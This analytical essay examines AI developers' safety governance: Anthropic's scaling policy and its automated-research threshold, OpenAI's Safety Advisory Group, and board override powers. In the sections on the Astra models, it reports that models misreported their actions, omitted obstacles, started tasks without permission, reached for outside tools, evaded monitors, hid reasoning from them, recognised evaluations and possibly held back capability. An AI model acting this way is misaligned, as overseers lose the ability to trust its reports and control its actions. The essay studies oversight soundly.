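Anthropic now commits to pausing only in two cases. It will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, until its own safeguards match theirs. Anthropic considers a third case likely, in which several companies are close to the frontier and some are careless.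 The policy does not require a delay in that case, although Anthropic would "strongly consider" one.

Amodei spoke more firmly on the day Anthropic went public, promising to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). The prospectus Anthropic had already filed seemed to promise less. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concluded from it that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

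### The record since 2023

Anthropic published the most useful evidence about compliance itself, in October 2024, after a year under the first version. It listed four lapses.

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation, the techniques that bring out the most a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.
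- Tests in one domain were not designed to provide the promised safety buffer, a sixfold margin of scaling between a model that passed and one that might be dangerous.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for its candour, because no outsider could have found the second or third without its help. The remedies are less reassuring. For the late evaluations, it extended the interval from three months to six. It also rewrote the ambiguous passage on tasks and noted in the new policy that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer. Weak elicitation was the only lapse for which it kept the requirement and promised to track its failures. These choices had decent technical reasons, since rushing tests makes them worse. But the officer both enforces the rules and proposes changes to them, and that year Anthropic more often changed the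 rule to fit its practice than the reverse.

The clearest public case of the old policy changing what Anthropic did came in May 2025. Version 2.0 had required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far from a dangerous threshold, so doubt was a reason for caution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. It had not concluded that the model would do so, but it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which included stronger protection of the model's weights and filters against dangerous requests. Because the company released the model on schedule with these extra safeguards, the case is little evidence of whether the officer could have held it back.

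Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. Under version 2.1, the only people ASL-3 security did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. Version 2.2 extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that at this level the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the model would hardly change the risk. That reasoning may be sound, but a company deciding whether it can meet a standard in the next few days is badly placed to judge how demanding the standard should be.

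On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of entry-level AI researchers, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Because of this doubt, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work, which its policy would have required in some form if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the system in which crossing a threshold made further safeguards mandatory.

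In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave selected organisations access to it for defensive work. This was the company's most visible restraint that year, but even version 3.4 of the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. To restrict a model for its hacking ability, the officer would need to rely on the general duty to approve relevant decisions.

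Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer would check that the officer signed, but not whether signing was the right decision. One such review should exist by now, but the update log on the company's policy page, which runs from 2023 to late May 2026, lists no completed review. Anthropic may have commissioned one privately, since the policy does not require it to publish the results.

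No public evidence shows the officer refusing anything. When Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in November 2026, Amodei announced and explained the decision, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. The absence of known refusals may reflect sound proposals or a weak check. The officer may also have usefully sent proposals back for changes before they became formal decisions. Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge, the kind of count that Rosenbacke and colleagues want.

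### The automated research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the most consequential finding in the policy's history, concerning the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI could make every other danger arrive sooner than safeguards can adapt. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A doubling in the rate of AI progress would also cross it, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

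Doubling here means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, which makes training nine times as effective. At double that rate, training would become 81 times as effective in a single year (9 × 9). The company must also compare the current pace with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to its research.

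In the August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the report's section on automated R&D with access to the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed in July. METR's Ajeya Cotra disagreed, based on a second, broader METR report. In a comment that appears in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

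Anthropic moved towards that view in documents for investors. It filed its prospectus on 26 October, and in an amendment at the start of November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it reported "a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, in the system card (the safety document it publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

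A week later, on the eve of the listing, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary written by AI.

Anthropic had good reason not to wait for proof, because measurements of progress lag behind the research that produces it. The company admitted to investors that it had recognised an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But a finding based on forecasts is hard for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that forecasts for future models were among the material they could not discuss. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating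 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish, who now leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving rivals a plan for going faster. On 5 November he promised the company's own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

The finding does not stop any training run or release. Mostly it calls for work that Anthropic had already planned: ambitious security projects; complete logs of critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour; deeper tests of its models' alignment; and internal attacks on its safeguards that find more weaknesses than its paid outside testers. Anthropic had started the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded the last of these goals as complete on 6 October, before the finding.

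No additional approval is automatically required either. The chief executive and the officer still decide, and the board and the Trust must consent only if Anthropic relies heavily on the marginal risk argument. The policy requires Anthropic to delay only if it clearly leads its competitors, or if every competitor at or near the threshold has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. A clear lead would be especially hard to show. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research, so it can hardly assume that they aren't trying to do the same.

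Outside review is the firmest consequence, but it applies only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare that the second condition is met. Whether the first is met is less clear, because Anthropic has found that it reached the threshold as a company but doubts that its newest released model did. It could therefore argue that no existing model triggers the review. However, its separate plans for the threshold call for at least one independent expert to review the Risk Reports, and the Trust can request a review at any time.

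When a review does go ahead, the reviewers receive a nearly complete report and can publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality, but they cannot block anything. Anthropic must send them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, unless the marginal risk argument has brought in the board and the Trust, the chief executive and the officer will have approved the report and could have put the plans that depend on it into effect.

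## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can advise on a model but not block it. The group dates from December 2023, when OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI revised the group's duties in April 2025.

OpenAI has published some of the group's findings. In April 2025, for example, it reported that the group had judged o3 and o4-mini to be below the High threshold. OpenAI rarely discloses whether the group favoured a release or whether the chief executive followed its advice.

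### From a score to a judgement

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, summarises the framework's first version as limiting deployment or development according to a model's level of risk. A dedicated Preparedness team rated each model, with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

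In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower ratings, which it said had played no part in practice. It also stopped re-running its capability tests on models with safeguards in place, an approach it now considered flawed, and began to assess each safeguard separately. This change is technically sound, because a model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may still comply when a user finds a way around its safeguards.

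Under the new version, OpenAI can release a model rated High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Deciding whether the remaining risk is small enough takes judgement, whereas an outsider could compare a score with a limit. The revision therefore made the group's judgement more important without giving the group more power.

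### Members, evidence and advice

The framework describes the group's members as OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, but does not name them. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms that leadership can renew, so the chief executive can replace a member who raises objections when that member's term ends. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects the post to rotate.

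The group receives two documents before a release. The first, the Capabilities Report, gives the results of automated tests run on every covered model. OpenAI sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches it may have crossed a threshold. The testers use the model's strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could achieve. Even then, they treat the result as a lower bound. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

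The second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out how the model could cause severe harm, which protections cover each route, how well they work and what risk remains. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion on this evidence, but it does not have to.

The group can then recommend deployment, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release. The framework does not include advice to abandon a release among these options, and under it the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group could still, in effect, advise against a launch by asking for a safeguard that nobody has built yet.

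The group has more than an advisory role on two matters. It approves the threat models (accounts of how an AI system could lead to disaster) on which OpenAI bases its thresholds. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, which matters because a model outside the framework needs neither report.

### What the chief executive can do with the advice

Leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and it can do so without the group. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it can't delay a release by withholding its opinion.

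Under the framework, the chief executive can launch a model even if the group finds its safeguards inadequate. If the group held a veto, he would have to persuade it, strengthen the safeguards or change the rule. The framework does not require him to give the group a written reason or tell the directors that he has rejected its advice. The board's safety committee can ask for information and the board can reverse the decision, but they would first have to learn of the disagreement.

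Under the framework, OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Any employee may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, and could compare that summary with what the company did. OpenAI also promises to explain publicly its reasoning for major deployments, but it does not promise to publish the group's advice.

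The chief executive also controls changes to the framework. The group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, and leadership decides. At Anthropic, the board must approve any change to the safety policy. The companies also differ on the marginal risk argument. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements without further approval. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic has no rule that it must stay more protective than the rival, though it may need the consent of its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to make such a change.

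In its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it maintains to comply with California and European Union law, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on the group's recommendations where available. The document refers readers to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. Since that appendix lets leadership reject the group's advice, a chief executive who did so would apparently not breach either document for that reason alone.

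The April 2025 version was apparently still in force in November 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, set no date for the promised rewrite, and three months later the company was still classifying new models by the 2025 thresholds. On 18 November OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the group. This is looser than the 2025 text, which has the group review every covered deployment, but the November statement also includes the research stage.

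### The board that came before

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, once had a joint Deployment Safety Board with stronger powers than the Safety Advisory Group. Either company needed the board's approval before deploying a sufficiently capable model. Most of what the public knows about how the board worked comes from press interviews.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft acknowledged that it had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

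The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, was about whether the model needed approval at all. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that chief executive Sam Altman had told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the joint board. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he denied saying so. The report relies on people's recollections of private conversations. A law firm that reviewed Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it.

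In both cases the approval power existed on paper, but the problem arose before anyone could use it. Microsoft ran the Indian test without asking, and at OpenAI two senior people had different accounts of whether approval was required. A veto works only if someone with no stake in the launch decides which launches are subject to it, and if any exemption is in writing. The present framework improves on the joint board on the first point because the group itself rules on doubtful cases, although leadership appoints its members.

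### The first years of the framework

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the first major test of the new system. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk into a single week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. An unnamed source told the paper that the company had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

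OpenAI later published a medium rating for GPT-4o, a level at which the 2023 rules allowed release. Nobody has shown that the rating was wrong. The complaint was that the company had set the launch date before the evidence existed, so the people responsible for recommending any delay were working against a public deadline.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier models. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned the shorter reviews in its coverage of the new framework. OpenAI made automated tests the default in that framework because it was releasing models more often. Automated tests can reasonably take days, but slower expert studies now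 depend largely on the Safety Advisory Group asking for them.

The Preparedness team's leadership also changed repeatedly. Aleksander Madry, its first head, moved to other research at OpenAI in July 2024, and his successor left the post the following year. In December 2025 the company was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The advisory group relies on the team for much of its evidence, though the turnover does not mean that the group stopped working.

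### High and Critical ratings

Since mid-2025 OpenAI has repeatedly placed models above its thresholds, at first as a precaution.

| Date | Model | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology and chemistry |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cybersecurity |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity |
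| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement |

The second of these led the Midas Project, a watchdog group, to allege publicly in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required against misaligned behaviour, and had therefore violated California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and read the requirement as applying only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods.

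The wording favours the critics, though not decisively. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework lists safeguards against misalignment before any large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. The neighbouring description of how a model could get round OpenAI's controls mentions long-range autonomy, which is presumably the basis for the company's reading. Under Anthropic's policy, one officer interprets such passages. OpenAI's group oversees adherence to the framework, but no provision states who settles disputes over what a safeguard requirement means.

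A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined Astra was Critical and that the framework had committed it to a pause. OpenAI's own *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, was more guarded, saying that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that the company had not classified the model. OpenAI paused some work on Astra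 and let other training continue under stricter controls.

OpenAI formally designated the model Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same post it judged the safeguards good enough for release, so it never publicly designated a model Critical before specifying safeguards. OpenAI can fairly reply that it had acted on suspicion for weeks, which is more cautious than waiting for proof. But in the 2025 framework it had also said it expected to update that document before any model reached Critical. Instead, it set out the new safeguards in blog posts and a system card.

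The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in a browser component. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. When experts then gave it a hardened browser and operating system, it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

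The evidence for the safeguards was harder to interpret. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI relies on further filters to catch what gets through. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification about how this simulation related to the model's training, and warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. OpenAI also disclosed in the card that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating reasoning out of the monitors' view.

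OpenAI concludes in *Path to Astra* that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the test the Safety Advisory Group has to apply. That suggests the group reviewed the case, but the post presents the judgement as OpenAI's and does not mention the group.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor. Little about the decision is documented. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope and did not communicate well with users about the work it had done.

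The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and had found it more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). In some tests, the model gave an inaccurate account of its actions. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), also relaying the Journal, added that the model sometimes started tasks without asking permission and tried to reach outside tools and services when that could be unsafe.

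Jain described a trade-off between a model that stops at every obstacle, which is safe but of little use, and one that pushes on, which is likely to exceed its permissions. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models but worse at staying within bounds. Jain also distinguished internal use, which has to be safe, from release to customers, for which the bar is "extremely high". ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, so the refusal may have applied only to release.

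This is the clearest public case of OpenAI withholding a finished model because of safety tests. It shows that the company can refuse a launch it has already planned, but not that the advisory group can. Jain spoke for the company and did not say who made the decision or what the group recommended. The group may have advised against release, or Jain's team may have concluded before the formal review began that the model was not ready. Either would fit the framework, because a model with Critical cyber abilities needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour as well as misuse.

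OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The Journal had reported in September that OpenAI planned to reuse the base of GPT-6.1 for further reinforcement learning, so the new model may be a retrained version of the shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better documents, cleaner code and lower prices.

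According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened the containment of internal training and testing, and restricted access to the more permissive versions of the model. It also adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, after finding that the model had become easier to jailbreak. Most of these changes are to the controls around the model.

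The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was better at evading the monitors in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. The second change weakens the evidence the advisory group depends on, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI's own tests showed little improvement in biological capabilities over GPT-6 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model was holding back, though weak or noisy tests could also explain the gap. When a model may be holding back, the 2025 framework calls for either a method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

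According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting to users was one of the two faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The new model may still be much better than the shelved one, but the comparisons Mowshowitz quotes are with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show whether OpenAI fixed the fault or accepted more of it. The group's recommendations on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra would help answer this, but OpenAI's framework does not require it to publish them.

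## Boards that can reverse a decision

When OpenAI's chief executive rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice, only the board of directors can overrule him. Every board has that authority under company law, but directors can do little with it if they first learn of a release from the news.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a body to the ordinary board structure. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of directors, can halt a release. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) select most of the company's directors but have little say over any particular model.

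### What an override needs

Directors have to hear about a decision before it takes effect. Anthropic's directors may see a Risk Report only after its approval. Directors don't run the tests or attend the launch meetings, so they mostly know what management tells them. A summary by people who want to release a model will tend to favour releasing it, even if every sentence in it is true. Directors therefore need to see the test results and any staff objections.

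The directors also need time to review the evidence. OpenAI reportedly tested GPT-4o for a single week, so they would have had to read the results, question the testers and vote just before the launch. Management has a reason to send the evidence early if a release needs the board's consent, but not if the board must object to stop it.

Independent directors do not judge their own work or the work of someone who controls their job. Owning shares creates a milder conflict of interest, since a delay can lower their value. However, independent directors usually know less about the technology. A drug company's chief executive may never have read jailbreak test results and will need an expert to explain them.

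If that expert and every document must reach the board through the chief executive's office, the chief executive can delay or soften a warning without refusing to pass it on. Safety staff need to be able to contact directors without the chief executive's permission, and directors need to be able to question staff without the chief executive in the room.

A board that reverses a decision then has to withstand the reaction. The chief executive can threaten to resign, investors can withhold money and employees can leave. These responses are legal, and a rule that protects the directors' seats does not prevent them.

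A board that fails to meet one of these conditions may fail altogether. If, for illustration, a board had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the five, it would reverse a bad decision about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Making one condition certain would raise that only to 41%. In practice the conditions are linked, because directors who hear early have more time and can explain themselves better afterwards.

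### The dismissal of November 2023

The last condition is hard to meet, as OpenAI's board found. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and the board reinstated Altman within five days. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

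According to Fortune, safety was reportedly one reason for the dismissal, but the law firm that reviewed it concluded otherwise. Either way, the directors were not trying to stop a particular model, so the episode is only indirect evidence about overrides.

Helen Toner, one of the four OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had not known in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. She said it had learned of the release on Twitter. If she is right, the directors could not have stopped the release beforehand, whatever their legal powers.

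The board could lawfully have ordered a delay or demanded more tests, but it had no established routine for doing so, and it used its power to dismiss Altman. Dismissal is a clumsy way to correct a decision about a model, because employees have to accept a new boss rather than wait a few weeks, and they can refuse by leaving. The directors also explained very little in public, so anyone deciding whom to support heard mostly from Altman's side. A board that held back one product and published its reasons might have met much less resistance, but this is a guess, because no one has tried it at a frontier developer against the chief executive's wishes.

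The opposite worry is a board that nobody can remove. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. Several American states sold almost $1 billion of pension holdings in Unilever after the brand took a political stand. A critic told the magazine that the independent directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, which could not easily remove them. An AI company's investors could make the same complaint about a safety committee that blocked releases without good reason. This is a reason to give such a committee a narrow power, such as delaying a release on stated safety grounds, rather than general control of the business.

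### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the SSC on 28 May 2024, just after it began training its next frontier model. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and OpenAI (2024) gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. Six of the nine original members were thus Altman or people who worked for him. They knew the company's internal procedures best, which suited a review of those procedures, but a committee with this majority was unlikely to overrule the chief executive.

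The committee recommended that it become independent, and the company agreed. Altman and the employees left the committee under the arrangements in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices*, published on 16 September 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general.

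Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, would oversee launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. The wording leaves it unclear whether the committee could order a delay alone. The committee would also receive reports on models already in use and talk regularly with safety and security staff, which would give it a source of information besides the executives.

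By then the committee had reviewed the launch criteria and safety test results for o1, a model that OpenAI began releasing on 12 September. OpenAI did not disclose what the committee concluded or whether it asked for changes. The board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is dated 15 September, so the committee apparently reviewed o1 before it had formal power to delay the release.

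OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve a new safety and security framework with clear criteria for launches. But the company's leadership controls changes to the Preparedness Framework, which may be a different document. If they are the same, management can change the launch criteria after the committee approves them.

### What the attorneys general required

A board can withdraw a resolution, so at first the committee kept its power only as long as the board allowed. That changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its nonprofit parent is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and because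 OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, she was in effect representing everyone.

Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, set out the promises she had obtained in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Several of them bear directly on an override:

- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit and oversees how the whole enterprise develops and deploys models.
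- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair cannot sit on the company's board, but may attend all meetings of that board and its committees and receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any further material on safety and security.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard stockholders' financial interests.

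The second promise matters most for the advisory group. If the chief executive accepts a risk that the group considers too high, the committee can still refuse, without having to show that anyone broke the Preparedness Framework. The promise lets the committee add protections but not order a release that management has held back, whereas an ordinary board could do either.

The third promise partly solves the problem of how information reaches Kolter. He can hear what the company's directors hear at the same time they do, but he still depends on management to put the evidence before them. The fourth promise deals with money, although it cannot stop a director from privately caring about it.

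A signed agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) repeats most of these terms and adds others. The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Taken literally, this is stronger than a power to delay, because a release that needs approval cannot start until the directors approve it. But the right must be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. If executives briefed the committee and went ahead unless it objected, the contract may preserve only that. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general, but the agreement does not require OpenAI to publish it.

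Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. An outside official can therefore go to court if OpenAI abolishes the committee or excludes its chair from meetings, a power that no company policy gives an outsider. Among the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, the agreement comes closest to a legally binding override.

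The agreement is binding in a limited sense, because it protects the committee's power to halt releases but does not oblige the committee to use it. If the directors reviewed a dangerous model and allowed its release, the attorney general would probably have to show that they had neglected their duty to the nonprofit's mission, which is much harder than proving that a meeting never took place. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority but does not need permission. Since the agreement provides that the committee "will continue" to have this power, OpenAI could probably adjust it but not remove it.

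Both documents name only release as something the committee can halt. The committee also oversees model development, and "mitigation measures" could be read to include stopping a training run, but neither attorney general made that explicit.

The independence rules are also narrow, permanently barring only the committee's chair from the company's board. Within a year of the restructuring, one more nonprofit director had to serve only on the nonprofit board. The other committee members may sit on both boards, and California settled for annual training on the duties they owe to each. The nonprofit's right to appoint the company's directors depends on a special class of shares, and its board may give up those shares.

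Reactions at the time differed on whether the formal powers would matter. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise opposition to the restructuring, saw two "silver linings" in the committee's power to halt deployments and the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. They can both be right, since Hedley was assessing the committee's formal powers and Weissman was assessing the nonprofit's record.

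### The committee's record

No public evidence shows that the committee has ordered a delay. The most likely candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026. But Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributed that decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, and the head of safety systems explained it. The committee may have pressed for the delay in private, or management may have decided before the question reached the directors.

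A committee can influence a company without refusing a request, because managers who expect a refusal may not ask for approval. But outsiders cannot tell whether a committee has this kind of influence or none. Without a known use or an observed test, the committee's power does not yet meet Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard for a stop authority.

The agreements do little to change this. Neither Delaware's published conditions nor the California agreement requires the SSC to publish its decisions or reasons. The company must report publicly each year on its progress towards its mission, but the report need not describe any safety reviews. California's attorney general is entitled to meet the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, but this entitlement does not cover the SSC.

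For each major release, the committee could publish when it received the evidence, when it made its decision and whether it required any changes. This would show whether the directors had days or hours to decide, without revealing any secrets about the model.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its outsiders power over who sits on the board. After a 2023 fundraising round, it created a special class of stock, Class T, for the Trust alone. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the stock lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors, and the number they could elect grew as the company reached set dates and funding milestones. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, confirms that these directors make up a majority of the authorised seats. The Trust does not vote on other matters that go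 to stockholders.

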